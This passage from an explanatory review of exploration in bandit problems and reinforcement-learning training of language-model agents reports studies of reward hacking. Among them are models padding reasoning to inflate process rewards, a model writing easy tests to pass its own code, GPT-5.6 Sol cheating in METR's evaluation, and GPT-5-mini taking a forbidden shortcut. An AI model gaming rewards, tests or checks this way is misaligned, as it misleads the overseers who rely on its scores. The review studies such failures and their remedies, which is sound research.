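| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

When the arms changed, on average, after every pull, the model did no better than random play, within the margin of error. The score also depended on memory, falling from 0.55 with 64 tokens to −0.05 with 32. In Frozen Lake, the model needed a longer memory because each episode takes more moves. Its score fell from 0.67 with 1,024 tokens to 0.12 with 256.

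Credit for distant rewards was unnecessary in the bandit tasks. When Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between episodes to zero, so that training rewarded only the immediate payoff, the model did about as well as before. It still varied its choices at first and became more consistent with experience. In Frozen Lake, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41, so credit across episodes helped there.

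They attribute the bandit result to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. The trained model makes no random draws, which real Thompson sampling requires, but its predictions vary with irrelevant details of the history in its context, and this variation might have a similar effect. They acknowledge having no theory to establish this.

Greedy choice may be a simpler explanation for what looks like exploration. Suppose each arm's chance of paying 1 is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After one failure, an arm's expected payoff is 1/3, while that of an untried arm is still 1/2. An agent that predicts these averages correctly and always takes the highest will therefore switch to an untried arm after that failure, even if it places no value on information. With only three arms, this can look like exploration and earn a good score. But if a mediocre arm paid well at the start, the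 agent would keep choosing it and could miss a better one.

These explanations are hard to tell apart using total reward. Rentschler and Roberts treat it as the best sign of exploration, but the greedy rule can earn just as much, as it did in Chen and colleagues' tests. Suffix failures would be more informative, particularly for the model trained only on immediate payoffs.

Their training method also avoids the problems that Chung and colleagues and Norman and Clune describe. All the training data came from random play collected in advance, so it covered every arm often enough, however greedy the model's own predictions became. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient similarly reaches the best arm from any bounded baseline if a separate policy collects the data and keeps trying every arm often enough. Chen and colleagues' models instead learned from their own choices, so a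 model that stopped exploring also stopped producing examples from which it could learn that exploring leads to higher reward.

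## When is early exploitation the right choice, and how can one tell?

Stopping exploration early is a mistake only if more exploration would have increased total reward over the remaining time. When few pulls are left, or many of the arms are good, a greedy agent may be doing the right thing.

### When few pulls remain

Suppose a familiar arm always pays s, and a new arm pays some fixed amount that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. One pull of the new arm reveals what it pays, and the agent then keeps the better arm. With n pulls left, trying the new arm instead of staying with the familiar one changes the expected total by

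$$\left(\tfrac12 - s\right) + (n-1)\,\frac{(1-s)^2}{2}$$

The first term is the immediate gain or loss. In the second, the new arm is better with probability 1 − s, and if so it is better by (1 − s)/2 on average, on each of the n − 1 later pulls. The sum is positive only if

$$s < \frac{\sqrt n}{1+\sqrt n}$$

| Pulls left | Trying the new arm pays if s is below | Expected gain from trying it when s = 0.8 |
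|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.67 | −0.24 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 5.68 |

With s = 0.8 and ten pulls left, an agent is right to ignore the new arm, even though that arm is better 20 percent of the time. Noisy rewards strengthen the case for exploiting early, because each pull reveals less and exploring takes longer to improve the total reward.

### When many arms are nearly as good as the best

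The same rule works when there are many new arms of this kind, if the best arm found so far is treated as the familiar one. An agent with 300 pulls should keep trying new arms until it finds one that gives a reward of about 0.95 or more, which takes around 18 tries on average. It should then stop exploring, even if a thousand arms are available.

An agent that settles on the wrong arm also loses less reward when there are many arms. If five arms have average rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the second-best is worse than the best by 0.17 on average, so an agent that always pulls it loses 50 over 300 pulls. With 100 arms, the average gap is 0.01 and the loss is 3.

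*Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves a result of this kind for noisy payoffs of 0 or 1. The agent pulls each arm once and then picks arm i with probability proportional to exp(η_t μ̂_i), where μ̂_i is the arm's average payoff so far. Because η_t rises over time, the agent's choices are fairly random at first and become almost greedy. The rule ignores uncertainty, so two arms with the same average are equally likely to be chosen even if one has been pulled once and the other a hundred times. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2017 that with only a few arms, any rule of this type has regret that grows in proportion to the number of pulls in at least one instance.

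The new result depends on a condition on the upper tail, meaning how common very good arms are. For small ε, the probability that an arm's average μ is within ε of the maximum of 1 must be roughly proportional to ε:

$$c_0\,\varepsilon \;\le\; P(\mu \ge 1-\varepsilon) \;\le\; C_0\,\varepsilon$$

Here c_0 and C_0 are positive constants. Averages drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 meet this condition. With m arms and T pulls, and with η_t rising at a suitable logarithmic rate, the expected regret then grows no faster than

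$$m + \frac{T}{m}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term comes mostly from trying every arm, and the second from settling on an arm that falls short of perfect by roughly 1/m. The bound is smallest when m is about √T, where both terms equal √T and the regret per pull shrinks towards zero as T grows. Bayati and colleagues had already proved the same rate for the purely greedy rule in 2020.

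The proof works because some good arms never have a bad run. If an arm's true average is at least 0.95, its observed average stays above 0.90 forever with probability at least 0.2. With 500 arms whose true averages are uniformly distributed, the chance that at least one arm meets both conditions is more than 99 percent. An agent can therefore abandon several excellent arms after unlucky payoffs and still have another. The guarantee weakens if very good arms are rarer than the condition requires.

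In simulations where the arms' average rewards were uniformly distributed, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret when there were few arms. With 5,000 pulls, the greedy rule began to have lower regret than Thompson sampling at roughly 200 arms. Overman and Bayati also gave the agents prior information about each arm. When this information was accurate, the greedy rule had almost no regret, but this is a weak test because the prior averages ranked the arms in the right order. When they added noise to the information, the greedy rule's regret rose because it committed to wrongly favoured arms.

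They suggest that a similar mechanism could explain why GRPO-style training often works without explicit exploration. If a language model already produces correct answers with reasonable probability, training only has to make those answers more likely, and losing one way of writing a correct answer does little harm if others remain. They offer this only as an analogy and say their result is far from a model of GRPO, because their arms share no parameters and there is no context or sequence of steps. The analogy also gives little reason to expect training without exploration to work on hard questions. If a model has a 2 percent success rate on a question, a group of eight answers contains no correct answer about 85 percent of the time.

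Chen and colleagues' bandits have only five arms, so this argument for acting greedily hardly applies to them. The averages in their Bernoulli family meet the condition, but with m = 5 and T = 300, the T/m term alone is 60, or 0.2 per pull, which is more than the average gap between the two best arms.

### Good averages and rare disasters

As in the earlier example of choosing among saved copies of a model, an agent with low average regret can still lose heavily in a few episodes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent is for. A news site can tolerate a few bad headline tests, but in a clinical trial the same pattern could mean giving most patients the worse treatment.

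Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that algorithms with the lowest possible average regret must have such disasters. They call an algorithm optimised if, in every instance of a family, it pulls each inferior arm only as often as a classic lower bound by Lai and Robbins requires. For normally distributed payoffs with standard deviation 1, that is about 2 log T/Δ² times in a run of T pulls, where Δ is how much worse the arm is than the best one. Let N_2(T) be the number of times the algorithm pulls the second-best arm. Under the conditions below,

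$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{\log P(N_2(T) > x)}{\log x} = -1$$

uniformly for x between T^γ and (1 − γ)T, for any γ between 0 and 1. The chance of pulling the second-best arm more than x times therefore falls only about as fast as 1/x. Ten times the loss is about a tenth as likely, so losses between 1,000 and 10,000 add roughly as much to the average as losses between 100 and 1,000.

The theorem assumes that successive payoffs are independent, that no two arms have the same average, and that all payoffs come from one exponential family with a single unknown parameter, such as normal distributions with a known variance. The family must also have a property called discrimination equivalence. If d(z, μ) measures how easily data from an arm with average z can rule out an average of μ, then for any μ_1 > μ_2,

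$$\inf_{z<\mu_2}\; \frac{d(z,\mu_1)}{d(z,\mu_2)} = 1$$

For normal payoffs, the ratio is (μ_1 − z)²/(μ_2 − z)², which approaches 1 as z falls. For payoffs of 0 or 1, the ratio does not approach 1 as z falls, and the tail is lighter. Fan and Glynn calculate this tail exactly for KL-UCB, an optimised version of UCB. If the two best arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the chance of pulling the second arm more than x times falls about as fast as 1/x^1.8. The exponent approaches 1 as the two probabilities get closer.

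A rough calculation with UCB shows where the 1/x comes from. Take normal payoffs with standard deviation 1, and let C = √2. Suppose that after n pulls the best arm has an unlucky observed average of z, below the second-best arm's true average μ_2. UCB ignores the best arm for the rest of a run of T pulls if z + √(2 log T/n) is below μ_2, which takes about n = 2 log T/(μ_2 − z)² unlucky pulls. The probability of such a low average is roughly

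$$e^{-n(\mu_1-z)^2/2} = T^{-\left(\frac{\mu_1-z}{\mu_2-z}\right)^2}$$

and the exponent approaches −1 as z gets lower. A few bad payoffs at the start are enough to ruin the whole run. For an overrated bad arm to do the same damage, its luck would have to hold for a large part of the run, which is exponentially unlikely. Fan and Glynn prove that when regret is large, the inferior arms' observed averages are still close to the truth, so the cause must be an underrated best arm.

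*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) gives a full proof of a version of Fan and Glynn's lower bound that covers any class of payoff distributions. For payoffs with finitely many possible values, it shows that a generalised form of KL-UCB has exactly the regret tail that the bound allows.

The tails of the regret distribution become even heavier when payoffs are noisier than the algorithm assumes. With two arms and normal payoffs, if the algorithm is designed for variance σ² but the true variance is σ_0², the tail exponent changes from −1 to −σ²/σ_0². The UCB that Chen and colleagues use as teacher and benchmark has C = 0.5, which would be the optimised choice for a variance of 1/8. Their Gaussian payoffs have a variance of 1, so the exponent is −1/8 and average regret eventually grows almost as fast as T^(7/8), close to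 the greedy rule's linear growth. These are limits for very long runs. Over 300 pulls, only 3 of UCB's 64 episodes had a suffix failure, so C = 0.5 is a sensible setting for runs of that length, though a poor one for a million pulls.

More exploration makes the tail lighter. Multiplying C by √(1+b) changes the tail exponent from −1 to −(1+b) and, in long runs, multiplies average regret by about 1+b. For example, raising C from √2 to 2 roughly doubles average regret, but the chance of pulling the second-best arm more than x times then falls like 1/x² instead of 1/x. With C = 2, average regret also still grows only logarithmically if the true variance is up to twice what the designer assumed.

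Fan and Glynn's theorem doesn't apply directly to Chen and colleagues' language models, which learned from 50-pull episodes and aren't optimised in the theorem's sense. But it does mean that a few disastrous episodes don't prove the training was bad, since even an algorithm with the best possible average has them. A designer who can't accept such episodes needs a different objective, such as one that penalises large losses more heavily.

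### The opposite error

Judging agents only by suffix failures would favour those that never stop exploring, such as epsilon-greedy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, epsilon-greedy had no suffix failures, but its average reward was 0.90 per pull, compared with UCB's 1.04, or 42 less over a 300-pull episode. Most of this loss comes from its roughly 30 random pulls, each of which yields about 1.16 less than the best arm on average.

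The same random pulls make a clean record very likely, even if the agent prefers the wrong arm throughout the second half of an episode. One pull in ten is random, so with five arms, each pull has a 2 percent chance of being a random pull of the best arm. Over the half-episode, the agent has about a 95 percent chance of pulling the best arm at least once.

*Can large language models explore in-context?* includes a measure that detects this error. The measure is the share of pulls that went to the least-used arm, multiplied by the number of arms, so an agent that uses all arms equally scores 1. In the paper's 100-pull test with five arms, the greedy rule scored 0.05, UCB 0.18 and Thompson sampling 0.28. GPT-4 had no suffix failures with two prompts that asked it for probabilities instead of a single choice, but it scored 0.41 and 0.49, and its median reward was below the greedy rule's. Each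 prompt was run only ten times.

### Judging a trained agent

An evaluator should first decide how long the agent will be used, because the same behaviour can be right for 50 pulls and wrong for 300. Tests should then cover that whole period, even if training episodes were shorter, and include payoffs noisier than those in training, as Chen and colleagues did. If UCB is the benchmark, its bonus should also grow with the standard deviation of the payoffs in the noisier tests, or it will explore too little.

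The report on such a test should give the whole distribution of regret, including the median, the worst tenth of episodes and the single worst episode.

It also helps to compare the agent with the best possible policy for its training horizon. In the example with s = 0.8, an agent trained on a ten-pull horizon should never try the new arm, and if that looks like a failure in a 300-pull test, the remedy is a longer training horizon. The best policy for 50 pulls does try the new arm, so an agent trained on that horizon that never tries it has failed to optimise its own objective, and a longer horizon might not help.

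The Gittins index gives the exact best policy for Chen and colleagues' raw reward over the training horizon. It applies when arms are independent and the discount factor is constant, and their training objective has this form because it treats the bandit as continuing after the last pull. The regret-shaped reward needs a separate numerical solution because dividing by the range makes each arm's score depend on the others.

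Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their results allow a simpler one. Over the first 50 pulls, the length of a training episode, the greedy rule averaged 0.91 per pull, while the 7-billion-parameter models averaged 0.81 with the raw reward and 0.84 with the regret-shaped one. Payoff noise alone would give the difference between two such averages a standard error of about 0.025, so the greedy rule's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that the models hadn't found the best policy even for a short horizon, and that their greedy behavior wasn't only a correct response to short training episodes, though a proper test would apply the training discount to both the rule and the models.

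### How many episodes are enough

Rare failures take many episodes to measure. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates p_1 and p_2, at the usual 5 percent significance level, an evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent episodes per agent. At pull 50, Chen and colleagues' larger model had a suffix failure rate of 1.6 percent with the raw reward and 3.1 percent with the regret-shaped reward. If those were the true rates, it would take about 1,500 episodes per agent to tell them apart, and the study had 64. The rates at pull 150, 4.7 and 6.2 percent, would take about 3,300. With 64 episodes per agent, an evaluator can reliably detect only very large differences, such as 5 percent against 21 percent.

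At 300 pulls each, 1,500 episodes require 450,000 model replies per agent. Testing both agents on the same instances can reduce this number, but only if the agents tend to fail on the same ones. More episodes can't replace repeated training runs with each reward.

An evaluator could use Fan and Glynn's finding about how very bad runs begin to design a test that takes less computation than full episodes. Chen and colleagues' models receive only a summary of pulls and averages, so the evaluator can write summaries in which the best arm had bad luck in its first few pulls and another arm has been used ever since. The evaluator can then raise the other arm's number of pulls from 50 to 100, 300 and 1,000 to find when, if ever, the model returns to the best arm. Each summary needs only a few replies from the model, and the evaluator can calculate separately how often such bad luck occurs. The test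 wouldn't replace full episodes, because a model can also fail in situations that the evaluator didn't think to write down.

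## What do other misspecified rewards teach about training language-model agents?

An agent can explore thoroughly, maximise its reward and still fail its designer, because the reward itself may favour the wrong behaviour. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that allows this. Let J_1(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J_2(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if the agent's possible policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

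$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

The regret-shaped reward meets this definition. In the earlier two-arm example with five pulls, trying arm B once earns more raw reward than never trying it (3.91 versus 2.5) but less regret-shaped reward (4.1 versus 4.5). The two rewards still rank some policies differently in longer episodes. With 50 pulls, trying B once is the best policy under both, but always pulling B earns more raw reward per pull than always pulling A (0.71 versus 0.5) and less regret-shaped reward (0.1 versus 0.9).

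If the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, almost every proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only exceptions are when the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically, or when one of them gives every policy the same value. Suppose the two rewards share a best and a worst policy, and the agent chooses between these policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode. Any other policy π has the same true return as one such mixture, say with a 60 percent chance of the best policy, and the same proxy return as another, say with a 40 percent chance. The mixture with a 50 percent chance then has a lower true return than π and a higher proxy return. This can be avoided only if the two percentages match for every policy, which means the rewards rank all policies the same way.

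*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackable proxies more narrowly, relative to a reference policy such as typical human driving in a traffic simulator. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

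In the five-pull example, the reference could be an agent that picks a random arm on every pull. Under that agent, the two rewards have a correlation of about 0.29, and the raw reward averages 3.03. The best policy under the regret-shaped reward earns a raw reward of only 2.5, so the proxy is hackable by this definition too. With 50 pulls, the proxy isn't hackable, because the best policy under it earns 39.9 and the random agent earns 30.3.

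An agent trained on a hackable proxy will not necessarily hack it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never reach the policies on which the rewards disagree. Chen and colleagues' models show no sign of hacking, since at both sizes the model trained on the regret-shaped reward earned at least as much raw reward as the one trained on the raw payoffs.

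### More capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied when agents exploit a bad proxy. They built nine proxies for four simulated tasks (highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained networks of different sizes on them. With five of the proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward, usually while scoring higher on the proxy. In four of these cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

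In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the car they controlled merge onto the highway. Larger networks stopped it before the merge, so the many cars already on the highway could drive faster while the stopped car's passengers remained stuck.

Greater capability didn't always lower the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the score. Pan and colleagues trained small specialised networks, so their results show that a sudden drop in true reward is possible but can't be used to predict when a language model would have one.

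*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, on the same tool-use tasks. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that warns against generalising from one model family. The comparison also can't show which part of R1-Zero's training caused the difference.

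### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce variance, which is also the purpose of the regret-shaped reward. It warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. A second network scored each step of the model's reasoning, and training maximised the sum of the scores. After 25 training steps the model collapsed, having learned to write high-scoring planning without solving the problem. By training step 80, its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent.

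They then replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum, so a solution scores only as high as its worst step. The table uses invented scores to show the difference.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and correct solution | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Plan and solution with an error | 1, 1, 1, −1, 0.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Short plan, no solution | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
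| Long plan, no solution | ten scores of 1 | 10 | 1 |
| One polite sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a response is scored by its lowest step reward, padding a plan no longer raises the score. Training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3 percent, slightly above the 48.3 percent from training only on whether the final answer was right. But because an extra reasoning step can never raise the minimum, a short, empty reply can still outscore a correct solution. At training step 270, the model trained only on process rewards began to give replies such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scoring network, which reads from left to right and rates a sentence without information about whether anything follows it.

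Another of their failures came from a baseline, which is supposed to leave the objective unchanged. They subtracted the average step score of the other answers from every step. If that average is 0.2, an answer with one step loses 0.2 and an answer with ten steps loses 2, even if both earned the same total. The subtraction therefore penalized each extra step, as the per-step constants discussed earlier did. Because the model controlled the number of steps, it learned to write its whole answer as a single enormous step.

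*PAPO* (2026) describes a slower collapse. With a reward only for reasoning quality, accuracy rose to 44.0 percent over 300 training steps. The answers then became much longer because verbose ones scored higher. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps, while the reward reached its maximum of 1. The designers changed the reward so that only correct answers could earn points for reasoning.

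Search agents have a similar problem when their reward adds points for good behaviour to points for correctness. In *What Broke & Why*, an agent could earn points for searching, citing sources and using the right format even when its answer was wrong. When its training score was about 0.50, the share of unseen questions it answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Doubling the maximum answer length didn't help.

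*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) compares two ways of giving a medical search agent a small format reward. When the reward counted for every answer, the format score rose steadily but correctness showed no clear improvement. When it counted only for correct answers, both rose. This comparison is better evidence for this remedy than a single repaired run, though it covers only one agent.

If the reward is 1 for correctness and up to 0.5 for good behaviour, giving the behaviour reward only when the answer is correct guarantees that no wrong answer scores above a right one. But the model then gets no process reward on questions it never solves, where that reward could have helped most.

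Even a reward meant to encourage exploration needs a limit to prevent exploitation. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0.1 for each turn in which it uses a tool, with the tool-use total capped at 1. Without the cap, failing after 30 such turns would earn 2, more than the 1.5 for succeeding after five. With the cap, failure earns at most 0 from these two rewards and success earns at least 1.

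Other repairs target one behaviour at a time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned points for criticisms that matched those of human reviewers, and it first learned to write far too many criticisms. The designers changed the score to penalise unmatched ones. The model then repeated the same criticism, so they told the scoring model to check for repetition. Each repair depended on someone noticing the problem.

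### When the true reward is known

In most of these reports, the designers could measure only whether the final answer was right. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can also grade the reasoning exactly. A 4-billion-parameter language model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request described by ten features. The program works out which features determined the decision and compares them with the ones the model cites.

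One proxy rewarded the model if the features it cited were enough to settle the decision. This rule doesn't penalize citing irrelevant features, and the two models trained on it ended up citing about eight features on average. After 150 training steps, their proxy score on unseen policies averaged 0.940, but their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the exact reward reached an average true score of 0.871. About two thirds of the gap in true score between the two groups was improvement that the proxy prevented, and the rest was decline from the starting point.

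Rewarding only the right decision failed in a different way, because the model already made the right decision almost every time. All its answers to a question therefore got the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. A proxy that couldn't distinguish between a few closely related features did no clear harm, because it rarely scored a worse explanation above a better one.

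### Cheating in tests

An evaluation score is also a proxy, and a model can exploit it without further training. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

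| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR tested a finished model, so the result doesn't show which training rewards, if any, led to the cheating. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

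### Finding too little or finding the wrong thing

More exploration can keep an agent from exploiting early and missing better options, but it can also lead the agent to hack its reward by finding an option the designer did not intend. Suppose a familiar option gives a reward of 0.5 and a better one gives 0.8, under both the proxy and the true reward, while a loophole gives 1 under the proxy and 0 under the true reward. An agent that explores little stays with the familiar option. With more exploration it finds the better option, and with still more it finds the loophole, after which its true reward falls to 0.

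*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) observed this kind of discovery in text games with loopholes. Models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found a loophole, and a model that had used a loophole once almost always used it again. The models kept a record of their earlier games but were not being trained, so the study doesn't show how training would affect this habit.

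An evaluator needs both the proxy score and the true score to tell the two failures apart. When the true score is low, a low proxy score suggests that the agent has missed something, while a high one suggests hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports both scores for language models in small grid worlds, where the models aren't told how the rewards work. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but gets its visible reward for stepping onto certain squares. GPT-5-mini began stepping back and forth between two squares, and averaged 9.4 in visible reward and 12.7 on the hidden measure of the intended objective. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.1 and 48.4 on the same two measures.

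Çağatan and Zhao describe GPT-5-mini's loop as reward hacking, but the loop earned less visible reward than completing laps did. It therefore looks at least as much like early exploitation, and better exploration could have raised both the visible reward and the hidden score. In Absent Supervisor, another of their grid worlds, a shortcut through a hazard reduces visible reward only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and averaged 28.1 in visible reward but 13.4 on the hidden measure. More exploration can't correct this, because the shortcut earns more visible reward whenever the supervisor is away.

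They then trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, and the gap between the two scores grew. They explain this as an exploration failure, in which models settle on a locally rewarding strategy before finding a safer one, but prompting the models to explore and rewarding higher entropy didn't solve it. That is less surprising where the safe strategy earns less visible reward, since training would move a model away from that strategy even after the model found it.

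### Shortening the horizon on purpose

A short planning horizon can make an agent stop exploring too early, as the discount factor showed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten it deliberately to prevent hacks that take several steps. Their name for the method stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't enter the update. The agent therefore gains nothing from preparing a hack, unless the preparation itself looks useful to the overseer.

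In the main test of MONA, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were demanding. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also influenced how the model wrote them, so the model learned to write correct tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Across ten runs of each method, MONA produced lower measured reward but better performance on the separate tests. Models trained with either method tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it, which shows that MONA works by changing what the agent learns from its exploration, not by limiting exploration.

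Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon in a grid world. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. An agent that first blocks the camera can score with two boxes. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon produced the intended behaviour and longer horizons produced the hack. With noisy approval, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed at the task. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without the hack.

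Blocking the camera, like an exploratory pull, gives up some reward now for more later. A short horizon discourages both, so the overseer would have to reward the agent separately for gaining information. Chen and colleagues' imitation reward does roughly this by combining a discount factor of zero with approval from UCB. The results with this reward suggest that an agent may still learn a greedier rule than the one its overseer follows.

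In theory, short horizons need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the one-step agent behaves optimally over the whole task if the approval equals the expected later return under the best policy. A designer would rarely know that return, just as they would rarely know the ideal potential. In practice, the agent can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that expert players at first took for a mistake.

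MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, and it stops working if the approval depends on real outcomes. In a second language-model task, hacking returned when approval was calculated by letting a frozen model finish the task. The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for current systems, for which it considers monitoring and repairs sufficient. Its evidence is also limited to two-step language tasks and a small grid world.

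### What designers can use

The best-supported lesson is to keep some direct measurement of the intended objective in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward came from an evaluator's judgements of its answers, and late in training its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Adding known correct answers to 10 percent of the prompts, or even 1 percent, prevented the collapse. Cheng and colleagues likewise got their highest average across five benchmarks, 53.3 percent, when they added checked answers for a tenth of the problems to process rewards. About nine tenths of the gain over process rewards alone came from one benchmark, so there is stronger evidence that checked answers improve stability than that they improve ability.

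Checked answers don't fully protect against exploitation. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a similar run, training collapsed at step 365, after the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct. The method also requires answers that someone can check, which many practical tasks don't have.

A designer can also test a proxy before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often each proxy ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The error rate was 50 percent for the reward based only on the decision, 21 percent for the one that ignored irrelevant features, and 3 to 5 percent for the harmless one with merged features. Proxies that overrated bad explanations did more damage than their error rates alone would suggest. The proxy that ignored irrelevant features did worse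 than the exact reward in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven, but the size of the damage varied too much to predict.

The regret-shaped reward would do well on such a test within a single bandit, because it always ranks the arms correctly. The agent also can't raise its score by sounding convincing, since the score comes directly from the hidden averages. The reward's ranking errors appear only when the test compares whole policies across instances with different ranges, so a designer would have to include those comparisons to find the errors.

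## What has been done to keep trained agents exploring, and how well does it work?

A remedy for early exploitation has to match its cause. Correcting the reward does little if the model never tries the neglected arm. If the model tried the best arm but stopped choosing it after unlucky results, a bonus for untried arms does nothing.

### Repairing the objective

The regret-shaped reward has the same best policy as the raw reward if the designer divides by one constant for the whole family of instances instead of by each instance's range. In the earlier two-arm example, where arm B gives a reward of 0.4 in 90 percent of instances and 3.5 in the rest, the average range is 0.39. If the designer divides by 0.39, trying B once scores 4.77 over five pulls, while never trying it scores 1.15. Dividing by each instance's own range reverses this ranking.

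The drawback is that instances with a wide range produce larger updates. In this example the better arm scores 0.26 in common instances and 7.7 in rare ones, so the rare instances would dominate training. The ranges vary much less in Chen and colleagues' Gaussian family, where the best arm would score 0.63 when the range is one standard deviation below average and 1.37 when it is one above. The change would do little harm there, though it might also have little benefit. Chen and colleagues didn't train a model on this version, so we can't tell from their results how much of the larger model's greed came from the division.

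A designer can add a hint to the reward through a potential that depends on the agent's whole history. When training covers many problems, such a potential doesn't change which learner is best, as explained earlier. Lidayan and colleagues tested this on two-armed bandits with ten pulls each. One arm paid with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, in random order. The agent, a small recurrent network, explored too much at first. The hint was the number of times it had pulled whichever arm paid first. Adding this hint as a potential lowered regret sooner, and training still reached the best strategy. When the hint was a plain bonus instead, the trained network exploited too heavily and never reached the lowest regret. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

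The hint is misleading when the bad arm happens to succeed first, which occurs in about 6 percent of instances if the learner switches arms after every failure. If the plain bonus has full weight, each further pull of that arm adds at least 1, while switching to the good arm gains only 0.8 in expected payoff, so the learner does better by staying. With a potential that returns to zero at the end of the episode, the last step subtracts everything the hint has added. The hint in this test encouraged exploitation, so the test doesn't show whether a potential can correct early exploitation.

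Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy for a single environment, and a potential that depends on the whole training history keeps changing from one episode to the next. Here Lidayan and colleagues also require that the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training. For any margin ε, there is then a training step after which every policy that maximises the shaped return comes within ε of the best possible raw return. Within one episode, the only part of the added reward that depends on the policy is the potential at the end. Because the potential never falls and can't exceed its limit, the advantage it can give any policy eventually becomes negligible. The theorem doesn't establish when that happens or whether training will find the best policy.

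They tested this version on a task with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, of 10. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far. Over 32 runs, the agent tried more levers than without the potential and still learned to pull the correct one every time. With an entropy bonus instead, it kept switching between the correct lever and others. That bonus was ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls, so pulling ten different levers in turn earned about 23 per step, compared with 10 for always pulling the correct lever.

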